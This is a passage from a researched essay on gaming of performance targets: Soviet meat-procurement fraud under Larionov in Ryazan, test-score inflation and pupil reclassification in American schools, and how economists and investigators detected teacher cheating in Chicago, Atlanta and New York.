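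High stakes and an absurd target were not enough by themselves to cause large-scale fraud. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region with a bullying leader who wanted to be the national meat champion. Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons in 1959, including 37,000 tons it had bought. Its total included only 3,100 tons of cattle still on farms and less than 1,000 tons of fictitious meat. In 1960 its leader raised the region's pledge to 180,000 tons, which officials said they could not have reached even by slaughtering every animal. Yet investigators found only 895 tons of false receipts for the first half of that year.

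Gorlizki attributes the difference between the two regions to trust. Larionov had worked with the same district leaders for years, promoted them and protected them when inspectors came. Five districts run by his close allies produced about 38% of the fictitious meat. The leader of the worst of these districts became a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the country's highest honours. Kirov's leader kept sacking people, so officials there had no reason to expect anyone to cover for them. Two regions are too few to confirm this explanation, but the comparison fits Harrison's finding that the largest frauds needed the most accomplices.

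Ryazan officials had already been falsifying milk figures since about 1954, and Khrushchev chose the region for the meat campaign partly because it had apparently tripled its milk yields. Because targets were ratcheted up from past results, the earlier fraud helped create a target that only a larger fraud could meet. Larionov went on to pledge 200,000 tons of meat for 1960.

In April 1960 a local procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev describing how his district had passed documents between farms, shops and the bank until the plan was complete. "Where is the meat?" he asked. The district leader responded by holding a public meeting where 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin, and more than 60 local dignitaries signed a letter calling him a slanderer. The fraud came out later that year anyway. Larionov killed himself on 22 September, the day before he was due to lose his post.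 The party expelled five leading officials, but prosecutors charged nobody in Ryazan. The region's farms had debts of almost 350 million rubles.

Harrison argues that the lying was not the worst possible outcome, since Larionov could have come closer to the target honestly only by killing more of the herd. Khlevniuk's *The Economy of Illusions* (2011) similarly treats cheating as a way people at the lower levels adapted to the system. That is a fair point about impossible targets, but other people still had to plan food supplies from the false figures.

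### Did managers cheat equally every year?

In 1956 Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. He accepted that Soviet managers overstated their output, but saw "no reason to suppose" that they did so more in one year than in another. If the overstatement was proportionally the same each year, growth figures would still be right. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5% both times. They report 105 and then 115.5, so reported growth is also 10%. If they instead add 15% in the second year, they report 126.5, and growth appears to be about 20%.

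Stephen Shenfield suspected in 1983 that fraud rose and fell with the difficulty of the targets. The economist Gregory Grossman had raised the same possibility in 1960. Neither had the data to test it.

Harrison's party cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and fell to zero or nearly zero after each peak. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain these waves. A crackdown should catch minor offences that officials had previously ignored, so the average fraud should become smaller as the number of cases rises. Harrison found instead that each additional case in a year went with an increase of more than 10% in the typical size of the frauds. The party's investigators also admitted in 1961 that they had neglected warnings about agricultural fraud, which is hard to reconcile with a crackdown.

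This is good evidence against equal cheating, but the case for Shenfield's explanation is weaker. Harrison has no measure of how hard the plans were in each year. The 1960 peak fits Shenfield well because it came during the meat campaign, and wartime plans were also hard. In 2016 Harrison concluded that Shenfield "was on the right track", but the earlier and longer study found no obvious economic triggers for the waves. It suggested that managers had copied one another because seeing others get away with fraud made it look safer.

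The meat campaign suggests that copying and target tension can reinforce each other. Kirov's leader later said it had been hard to restrain himself when other regions were promising two or three times their plans. One of those regions was Tula, next to Ryazan. Kometchikov's *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* describes Tula's own scandal. Once regional leaders copied one another's promises, each region had a harder target, and people had a reason to cheat and many examples to follow.

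The 1960 peak may partly reflect increased policing. Harrison dates each case by when the fraud happened, and Khrushchev approved investigations in other regions after the Ryazan scandal. A search in 1961 would therefore uncover frauds from 1960 and make that year look worse than earlier ones. The growing size of the frauds is some evidence that the peak was real, but it is not conclusive because nobody knows how the party chose which complaints to investigate.

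### The frauds nobody found

The party's files are poor data for estimating how many managers cheated or how large a typical fraud was. They contain fewer than five proven plan frauds a year, though the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of enterprises. Central investigators received more than 10,000 complaints a year about all kinds of misconduct and took up about 1,000. More than half of the plan-fraud cases came from the area around Moscow, where a fifth of the population lived.

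Harrison tries to estimate how many cases are missing from the files, where even the smallest frauds were mostly more than 1% of the plan. If minor frauds were many times more common than major ones, as surveys of scientific misconduct suggest, perhaps one minor fraud in a thousand reached the records. That estimate depends on assumptions nobody can check, but it reconciles the archives with the émigrés' accounts, because small frauds could have been routine even though the surviving files are full of large ones.

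The same problem affects the ranking of methods. The files contain only five cases of hidden reserves, which could mean that the method was rare or that it escaped detection. Harrison also finds fewer medium-sized conspiracies in the files than a standard statistical curve would predict, and infers that groups of about three to five people were best at avoiding detection. That may be true, but it follows only if conspiracies as a whole, including undetected ones, fit that curve.

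### The missing low-stakes comparison

The records cover no period when similar Soviet managers' pay and careers did not depend on the plan, so there is no comparison group for testing directly whether stakes cause gaming. Harrison found investigations of elaborate plan frauds from the 1930s, when the command system was still new, but nobody has counted them systematically. There are no comparable data after 1962. The Soviet evidence is therefore more informative about the effects of making targets harder than about the effects of raising the stakes.

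The economic reform of the 1960s gave profits a larger role in judging enterprises, but differences between firms under the old and new rules could have existed before the reform. *Problems of Raising Efficiency* points out that the authorities moved only the most efficient enterprises to the new rules at first. The reform also changed what managers had to achieve, but achieving it still mattered.

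Penalties became much harsher, at least for a while. During the crackdown of 1946–47, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people they tried and sentenced four to death. By June 1947 Russia's justice minister reported hardly any new cases, and none for offences committed since the decree. Severe punishment may have frightened managers into honesty, or prosecutors may have lost interest, as they usually did once a Soviet campaign ended. In normal times, four out of five party cases ended in a transfer or something milder, a small risk compared with a large monthly bonus.

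On the size of rewards, Harrison cites a 2009 survey of companies in more than 50 countries by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Accounting fraud had occurred at 6.6% of firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 10.5% of firms where up to half of executive pay depended on performance, and 15.5% of firms where more than half did. The pattern is consistent with high stakes causing fraud, but firms that pay large bonuses may differ from other firms in size, industry or how hard they look for fraud.

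## Test scores that rose faster than learning

Gaming is easier to study in American schools than in Soviet factories, for which there is no second set of output figures on which nothing depended. From the 1980s onwards, many states and districts used test scores to reward or punish schools, and researchers could compare those scores with results from another test that carried no consequences. An independent measure used as a check is called an audit measure. If official scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does, the difference is called score inflation.

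As in Texarkana, scores can become inflated because a test covers so little of a subject. Suppose third-grade maths consists of 400 skills and a test asks about 40 of them. A pupil who has mastered 60% of the skills should get about 24 questions right. We can reasonably infer from that score that the pupil knows about 60% of the subject, as long as the pupil knows the tested skills about as well as the untested ones.

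Now suppose the questions always come from the same 100 skills, and teachers notice. They spend more time on those skills, and mastery of them rises to 90%. They take that time from the other 300 skills, where mastery falls to 50%. The pupil now gets 36 questions right, but has mastered 90 skills from the first group and 150 from the second. That is 240 out of 400, or still 60%.

If the district then switches to a test that draws on a different 100 skills, the average score drops to 50%, then climbs back to 90% as teachers get used to the new test. Pupils who take the old test by then do worse on it than earlier pupils did, because their teachers have stopped preparing them for it.

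### The district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) looked for this pattern among third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district published each school's results on ordinary commercial multiple-choice tests, and people there regarded the stakes as high. The district used one test until spring 1986 and a different one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

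The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of schooling. These are the results for the median school:

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | not given | 3.6 | 3.4 |

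Maths scores followed the predicted pattern, falling by more than five months when the test changed and recovering within three years. But by then pupils did about four months worse on the old test than pupils had in 1986. Part of the initial fall came from the new test's norms (the national results its publisher used for comparison), which were seven years more recent and harder to match.

Reading scores fell by eight months and never recovered. Pupils in 1990 also scored four months lower on the old reading test. Since they had gained little on the new one, their reading may really have declined. The evidence for inflation is therefore much stronger in maths.

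Roughly 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so differences between year groups don't affect the comparison. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the district's test and at the 51st on the old one, after an adjustment for the newer norms. The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content but included open-ended questions. They tried it in two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored lower on it than on the district's test, by 15 percentile points in maths and 7 in reading.

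Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check whether this explained the 16-point gap, Koretz and colleagues gave some of them a parallel form of the district's test, with different questions of the same kind. Median scores were within two percentile points of the official ones, so low effort probably doesn't explain the gap, although practice from the official test could have offset some loss of effort. Teachers can't have relied mainly on drilling the exact questions, because pupils did about as well on new ones. More probably they had learned which topics and formats the test tended to use.

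A bigger limitation is that the district's old test had also mattered in 1986. The study shows that what pupils had learned was specific to the test in use, but without a similar low-stakes district for comparison, it can't show that the stakes were the cause. A school that bought new textbooks to match a new test might teach less of what the old test covered, even without pressure to raise scores.

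A critical review, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and complains that this study does not identify its district or tests. Nobody else can check the results, but the researchers had to promise confidentiality to get access. School officials with inflated scores have good reason to avoid an audit, and even with that promise, one of the main sites withdrew weeks before the testing because of the political risk.

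### Why NAEP works as an audit measure

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test run by the federal government, makes such audits possible without a district's permission. It tests samples of pupils across the country and in individual states. It does not produce scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains nothing by coaching for it. Trained outsiders usually give the test instead of the class teacher. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more of a subject than one child could get through in a sitting.

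NAEP has weaknesses too. It does not test every subject or grade each year, and pupils may make little effort, though this shouldn't distort the trend if their effort stays constant. A state may also teach worthwhile things that NAEP doesn't cover, so we should expect some difference between the two tests.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues used the national NAEP test to check the "Texas miracle", a steep rise in scores on the state test, the TAAS. Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by about 0.13 to 0.15, and reading scores were also rising in the rest of the country.

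The tests also differed on the gap between black and white pupils, which shrank substantially on the TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils were doing more narrow test preparation, although some white pupils may simply have reached the top of an easy test.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But the correlation between a school's TAAS maths average and its average on the other maths test was 0.02, so the TAAS average was almost no help in predicting the other. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, so this may not have been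 true of the whole state.

Some of the Texas gains were real. Fourth-graders' NAEP maths scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase, though TAAS scores rose by much more. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another RAND team had celebrated the state's NAEP gains shortly before Klein's team published its criticism, two weeks before the presidential election. The two teams were asking different questions, and Texas could be doing better than other states while still reporting inflated TAAS gains.

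Kentucky's test, KIRIS, relied heavily on written answers, which reformers hoped would make it worth teaching to. Yet Koretz and Barron, in a 1998 RAND study, found that fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while the state's NAEP reading scores did not rise. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. The reported gains continued, and White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, described increases in every subject. Weeks later, according to Education Week (1998), reviewers of the testing system wrote that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed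 the system.

Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states besides these two, including some with quite different tests.

### Chicago and the pupils near the pass mark

In Texas and Kentucky, the comparison is between different tests. Chicago offers more direct evidence of the effect of stakes, because its schools were already using the tests before the city and state attached consequences to them.

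In 1996 Chicago began to put elementary schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also sent pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade to summer school if they missed a lower cutoff, and made them repeat the year if they failed again. The economist Brian Jacob found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) that maths and reading scores rose sharply, compared both with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils, however, did no better on a state exam with low stakes. His analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort. Teachers also moved time away from science and social studies, which did not count.

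Chicago's schools were judged by how many pupils passed, which gave them a reason to favour some pupils over others. Suppose a school values each additional pass at 10 units of resources, and extra teaching for one pupil uses 1 unit. The teaching is worthwhile if it raises the pupil's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. The school therefore benefits from teaching a pupil whose chance would rise from 40% to 60%, but not one whose chance would rise from 2% to 5% or from 97% to 99%.

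In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) set out a model of this kind and tested it in Chicago, using both the 1996 reforms and the federal No Child Left Behind Act. The act, signed in January 2002, required every state to test pupils in grades three to eight and to sanction schools where too few were "proficient". In Illinois, it turned an existing low-stakes state test into a high-stakes one within a year. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders in 2002 with those in 2001, dividing them into ten groups by their third-grade scores.

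Pupils in the third to ninth groups from the bottom did better than expected. The sixth group gained the most, at about 0.13 standard deviations in maths and just under 0.1 in reading. The two lowest groups, whose pupils had less than a 10% chance of passing, did not gain in either subject, and the lowest lost about 0.04 standard deviations in maths. When Neal and Schanzenbach compared two later years in which the stakes had not changed, they did not find this pattern.

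The 1996 reforms produced a similar pattern among fifth-graders. Sixth-graders, who also had to avoid summer school, gained more at every level, with some evidence of gains even in the lowest group. The summer-school cutoff was low enough that pupils in that group had almost a 20% chance of reaching it in either subject. This fits the earlier point about target tension, that people have little reason to respond to a target they can't reach. But the sixth-graders also faced consequences themselves, so the easier target may not fully explain their larger gains.

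Neal and Schanzenbach did not observe how teachers spent their time, and schools could have produced the same results by pitching lessons at the middle of the class. More direct evidence comes from a middle school in Rockville, Maryland, where a staff member told the Washington Post about the principal's instructions: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."

Focusing on pupils near the pass mark is gaming even if those pupils learn more. The pass rate is supposed to show how well a school teaches all its pupils, but a school can raise it by improving the results of a few. Raising the pass mark in the name of high standards can make this worse by putting a pass out of reach for more children.

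### Pupils who did not count

Schools can also raise their results by changing who takes the test. In the 1990s Florida introduced a state exam, the FCAT, and excluded pupils with most kinds of disability from schools' results. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils in six large counties from 1991 to 1999 to see whether schools reclassified weak pupils as disabled.

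The share of pupils in the exempt categories had already risen from 7.3% to 8.8% before the exam began in 1996–97, and it reached 10.8% two years later. The change between third and fourth grade was the most revealing, because fourth grade was the first in which scores counted. Among poor pupils not yet classified as disabled, the share whom schools reclassified on entering fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The share stayed at 1.9% among better-off pupils, and there was no significant change at the other elementary grades compared.

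Figlio and Getzler compared each pupil's classification before and after the exam, allowing for existing trends, and estimated that the exam increased classification by about 5 percentage points among poor pupils and 1 point among others. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the raw rates, which rose by only 2.6 points among poor pupils between the last year before the exam and 1998–99. All six counties introduced the exam at the same time, so none can serve as a comparison. The fourth-grade pattern makes gaming a convincing explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

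Some reclassified pupils may have needed the extra help. Others were probably put in the wrong classes, at nearly twice the usual cost per pupil. Florida later offered vouchers to all pupils in special education, so a school that reclassified a child risked losing the child and the funding. No Child Left Behind made schools include disabled pupils in their results and report them as a separate group, which removed the simplest reason to reclassify. Figlio and Getzler pointed out that this also created a new reason, because a school could raise the disabled group's pass rate by adding able pupils with mild dyslexia.

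Figlio also examined suspensions. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that his study covered 504 Florida schools and 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils. Schools always tended to punish the lower-scoring pupil more harshly, but the difference grew substantially around the time of the exam, and only in the grades where the results counted. On average, low achievers were suspended for 2.35 days and high achievers for 1.91. Jay Greene, an education researcher who had studied the Florida system, considered the study valid but the effects fairly minimal. A state official said the incentive had disappeared in 2002, when Florida began to reward schools for improvement.

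Some schools used a subtler method. Figlio and Getzler cite a study by Figlio and Winicki, which found that Virginia schools facing sanctions changed their lunches during testing periods to include more of the nutrients known to improve short-term mental performance. This did not harm pupils, but it could raise their scores without the schools having taught them more.

### Real gains under No Child Left Behind

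Pupils may still have learned something from high-stakes testing. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) estimated the law's effect on NAEP scores by comparing states that already held schools accountable for their results before 2002 with states that did not. The law changed less for the first group.

They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.22 standard deviations. They also found signs of improvement in eighth-grade maths, mainly among lower-achieving groups, but no evidence of better reading in either grade. The estimate depends on the two sets of states being otherwise comparable. Still, these are NAEP scores, so narrow coaching for a state test is unlikely to explain the gains. The stakes seem to have produced some real learning, in the same subject and grade as the strongest NAEP gains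 in Texas.

Maths was also where Koretz and colleagues found the clearest inflation. Children learn maths mainly at school, while their reading depends more on what happens at home, so schools under pressure can raise maths scores more than reading scores, by both honest and dishonest means.

Defenders of testing argue that teaching to a good test is simply teaching. If a driving test makes candidates park and drive in traffic, practising for it is learning to drive. The Brazilian admissions exam supports this view, since pupils who prepared for it seem to have learned things useful at college. Neal and Schanzenbach cite the economist Edward Lazear's argument that even a narrow test can help struggling pupils, who may give up when a test could ask about almost anything but work harder when they know what to study.

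The argument is sound for skills worth having in themselves, such as multiplication or writing a clear paragraph, but it fails when people use the score as evidence of the many things the test left out. Kentucky's experience suggests that demanding questions aren't enough to prevent this if teachers can predict them. A state could vary the topics and formats each year, though this would make scores harder to compare.

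It is also unclear how much learning suffers in subjects without stakes. Jacob found that Chicago teachers moved time away from science. Winters, Wagner and colleagues (2008) compared Florida schools that had narrowly received an F for their maths and reading results with schools that had narrowly avoided one. Science did not count towards the grade, but pupils in the F schools improved in it too. Better reading and maths may help with science, or pressure from the grade may have led schools to improve their teaching generally.

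### When states change the pass mark

States can also raise their pass rates by lowering the pass mark, which requires nothing from teachers or pupils. No Child Left Behind let each state decide what score counted as proficient, and the law that replaced it in 2015 still does. Wisconsin and Oklahoma changed their pass marks in 2024. In 2025 Illinois lowered its marks in English and maths, arguing that the old ones labelled pupils who were on course for college as below standard.

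Illinois may well be right about that, but a lower pass mark means the new pass rate can't be compared with the old one to judge progress. If 40% of pupils score 60 or more and another 12% score between 55 and 59, moving the mark from 60 to 55 raises the pass rate from 40% to 52%. Average scores do not change, which is one reason Klein and colleagues compared averages instead of pass rates. Across the country, average NAEP reading scores fell by two points in both fourth and eighth grade between 2022 and 2024. If a state reported a jump in reading proficiency over those years, the first thing to check would be whether it had lowered the pass mark.

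## Cheating by teachers in Chicago, Atlanta and New York

Cheating is the clearest form of gaming in schools. When a teacher replaces a pupil's wrong answer with the right one, the score rises but the pupil learns nothing, whereas coaching is legal and may teach pupils something. Cheating is hard to count because the people who do it hide it.

Chicago's 1996 reforms, which introduced a probation rule for schools and a promotion rule for pupils, are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether higher stakes cause cheating. The city had previously used its exam, the multiple-choice Iowa Test of Basic Skills, mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. Under the reforms, schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national reading norm faced probation, and could lose their entire staff if they failed to improve.

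Cheating was easy both before and after the change. The exam papers usually reached schools a week or two early. After the exam, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by removing stray marks and darkening faint answers, so they had a legitimate reason to go over pupils' work with a pencil and an eraser.

### How to find a cheating classroom

In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2003) used the answers that Chicago pupils in third to seventh grade gave to every test question between 1993 and 2000. They did not have the answer sheets and could not look for erasures, so they looked for classes that showed two signs of cheating at once.

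One sign was a large gain that vanished the following year. Pupils keep some of what a good teacher taught them, but they keep nothing from a teacher who corrected their answers. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same grade, subject and year, and ranked the same pupils' gain in the next year in the same way. They then calculated:

fluctuation = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

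The maximum score is 2. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71, but if its rank falls to an ordinary 0.50 instead, it scores 1.15.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

- Many pupils gave identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, when their other scores and backgrounds made those answers unlikely.
- Pupils' answers were unusually similar across the whole test.
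- Their answers were very similar on some questions but not on others.
- Pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other pupils who had the same total.

Either sign can occur without cheating. Scores might fluctuate because a class had a bad teacher the year after a good one, and answers might be alike because everyone had spent months on fractions. In ordinary classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large fluctuations jumped. Suppose 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers and, based on the pattern in other classes, we would expect 60 of them to have a large fluctuation too. If 260 do, cheating probably explains the extra 200.

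Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that serious cheating took place in about 4–5% of classrooms each year. Different cutoffs gave figures between 3.4% and 5.6%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed some kinds of cheating. When they altered real data to imitate a teacher who corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught only 4% of the cases. It also did not cover teachers who allowed extra time or filled in blanks at random. False alarms were rarer than missed cases. The method flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced a large gain, and it found no cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classrooms.

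### What happened after 1996

Across all classrooms, cheating rose slightly under each new rule, but in the main comparisons the increase could have been due to chance. Cheating rose more clearly in weak classes. For this analysis, Jacob and Levitt counted a class as cheating on a test if it was in the top 5% on both signs, as about 1.1% of classes were. Among classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, one rule raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65. In their text, Jacob and Levitt attribute the smaller increase to probation and the larger to the promotion rule, but the coefficients in their table imply the reverse. A weak third-grade class taking the reading test came under both rules, so its chance of cheating rose by about 1.1 percentage points, roughly equal to the base rate for all classes.

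Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The stakes were low for them because few of their pupils were likely to repeat a year and few of their schools were close to probation. Another event in Chicago in 1996 could explain this pattern only if it affected weak classes but not strong ones, so the pattern is good evidence that the stakes caused some of the cheating. The average effects also became significant, at 0.2 to 0.3 points, when Jacob and Levitt compared classes within the same school and year. They could make this comparison because probation depended only on reading and the promotion rule covered only certain grades.

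A modest threat was enough to prompt cheating. No elementary school on probation lost its staff during these years, and the promotion rule did not directly affect teachers' pay.

Teachers also cheated less where it was harder or less useful. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where teachers needed two sets of answers. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Those who cheated altered fewer answers for pupils whose scores did not count, and most often helped pupils somewhat below the national norm, who could pass it with a few more correct answers. This fits the earlier calculation in which a teacher weighs the gain from cheating against the burden and the risk.

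Cheating in Chicago predated the new rules. In the mid-1980s a district researcher, Carol Perlman, identified 23 suspect schools, partly because they had many erasures or had ordered far more blank answer sheets than they needed. On a supervised retest, they did much worse than 17 comparison schools. In Jacob and Levitt's later sample, about a fifth of the class tests came under the promotion rule and an eighth under the probation rule. Even with the larger average effects, the two rules account for less than a tenth of the suspected cheating from 1993 to 2000. Some of the rest will be false alarms, and the calculation would miss a rise that affected all classes equally, but many teachers seem to have cheated when the formal stakes were low.

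### The 2002 retest

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, let the economists Jacob and Levitt choose classrooms for a retest. They based their choice on that spring's score gains and answer patterns, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. Three or four weeks after the official exam, staff from the central office gave a different version and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms.

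The table shows pupils' gains since spring 2001, first on the official exam and then on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classrooms | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Maths, official | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
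| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the most suspicious classes, more than half of the reading gain disappeared within weeks. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept theirs, so low effort on a test that didn't count can't be the main reason for the drop. Luck can't be the main reason either. Classes picked for unusually good results tend to do worse next time, but in maths the first and third groups started almost level, and the suspicious group lost three times as much. Teachers in the second group seem to have cheated to hide that their pupils had learned only half as much as usual.

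The retest shows that the method can find teachers who cheated, but it doesn't by itself show why they did. The district later investigated 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam, so teachers had had very little reason to fear punishment.

### Atlanta's targets

Beverly Hall became superintendent of Atlanta's schools in 1999 and set yearly targets for every school and grade, based mainly on Georgia's state test. The Governor's Special Investigators, in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011), describe a system much like the Soviet ratchet. If 60% of fourth-graders met the maths standard one year, the target for the next year might be 63%, even though the next fourth-graders were different children. Schools with poor results had to improve more than the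 others. A school that reached 60% by cheating therefore had to gain another three points the following year.

If a school met 70% of its targets, every employee, including the bus drivers, received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. At a compulsory annual celebration, staff from successful schools sat on the floor of the Georgia Dome, while staff from unsuccessful schools sat in the highest seats. The threats were probably more important than these rewards. Hall gave principals three years to meet their targets, with "No exceptions. No excuses", and replaced 90% of them during her tenure. Principals passed the pressure on to teachers through bad evaluations and threats of dismissal. One principal made a teacher with low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting.

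The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported improbable gains at an Atlanta school in December 2008. The state then had the testing company count the erasures on the 2009 answer sheets of every elementary and middle school in Georgia. The company flagged a class if its number of changes from wrong to right was more than three standard deviations above the state average. Chance alone would flag a few classes in a state that size, so a school's share of flagged classes is better evidence than any single flagged class. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools, the company flagged over a fifth of the classes, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. Many Atlanta classes were between 20 and 50 standard deviations above the average, which chance cannot explain.

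Parks Middle School was the worst school, with 89.5% of its classes flagged by the company. In a new principal's first year, the share of its eighth-graders who met the maths standard rose from 24% to 86%. A teacher told the investigators that he had cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied them, and resealed the plastic with a lighter. Teachers later met to change the answers. The testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so the principal got him out of the building, once by taking him to a "retirement lunch".

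The investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, of whom 82 confessed. In one class, a child passed the test even though he sat under his desk and refused to take it. Some pupils lost their right to extra help because their false scores were too high.

### Pressure, or a lack of checking?

The investigators concluded that pressure to meet the targets was the main cause, and nearly every teacher who confessed said the same. Those teachers had an obvious reason to blame pressure, but a comparison with the rest of Georgia supports their account. Schools elsewhere in the state took the same test under the same federal law, so federal stakes alone can't explain why cheating was so much worse in Atlanta.

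But Atlanta also protected staff who cheated. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), from the Office of Governor Nathan Deal, reports that the district ignored clear warnings from as early as December 2005. The first person to report cheating to the investigators had already told his superiors, who reprimanded him and cleared the people he accused. Teachers in Atlanta therefore had more to gain from cheating and less to fear than teachers elsewhere in Georgia, and the evidence does not show how much each factor contributed. The investigators traced cheating back to 2001, but there is no comparable evidence from before Hall arrived.

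The 2010 results suggest that checking mattered a great deal. By then the erasure analysis was public and the state had sent observers to some schools. The district still set targets, but the share of flagged classes at Parks fell to 4%. Some principals claimed that pupils had become afraid to erase. The investigators responded by citing a principal who had organised cheating at Cook Elementary and then moved to the BEST Academy. The flagged share fell from 40.7% to 5% at Cook, which now had observers, and rose from 3.9% to 19.4% at BEST, which had none.

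Individual leaders must have mattered too, since a few Atlanta schools had no flagged classes in 2009 even though they had the same superintendent as the others. Large Soviet frauds similarly needed local leaders whom their accomplices trusted.

Prosecutors in Atlanta used a law against organised crime. According to Education Week (2015), a grand jury indicted 35 educators in 2013 and 12 went to trial, where the jury convicted 11 of racketeering and acquitted one. The judge sentenced three regional directors to seven years in prison, then reduced this to three years because, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Atlanta cheating scandal* reports, he kept thinking that something was wrong. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal* adds that two of the 11 lost their appeals and went to prison in 2018, and that the last defendants made deals to avoid prison. The district's own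 remedy, which was closer to Jacob and Levitt's, was a plan to investigate any school whose scores rose by more than a set amount (Education Week, 2011).

### New York's missing scores

In New York, the distribution of exam scores showed that teachers were adding points. High school pupils there must pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The main pass mark is 65 out of 100, and a mark of 55 used to be enough for a basic diploma. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including the essays. State rules also required a second marking of any maths or science paper that scored between 60 and 64, so teachers knew which pupils had just failed.

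In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied about 1.6 million core exams taken by pupils in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out the scores around the pass marks, and compared it with the actual numbers. For example, the curve might predict 1,000 pupils at each score from 60 to 65, when 600 actually got each score from 60 to 64 and 3,000 got 65. There would then be 2,000 too few pupils just below the pass mark and 2,000 too many on it, so teachers would probably have raised about 40% of the near misses.

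The real figure was 44%, or about 6% of all exams. The practice was also far more widespread than cheating in Chicago, since no significant group of schools had a rate near zero.

It ended quickly. The Wall Street Journal exposed the pattern in February 2011, and in May the state's Board of Regents banned second markings. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools had central marking. These are the estimated shares of near misses at the 65 mark that teachers raised:

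| June exams | Pilot schools | Other schools | Marking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Own teachers, with second markings |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Own teachers, no second markings |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central marking in pilot schools only |

By 2013 the practice had disappeared everywhere. Bad publicity may explain part of the fall in 2011, but in 2012 all schools had the same publicity and only the pilot schools changed. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, though their earlier results were similar to those of other schools. A score of 65 was still just as important for graduation, so New York stopped the gaming without lowering the stakes, by having people who did not know the pupils mark the papers.

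### Sympathy for pupils

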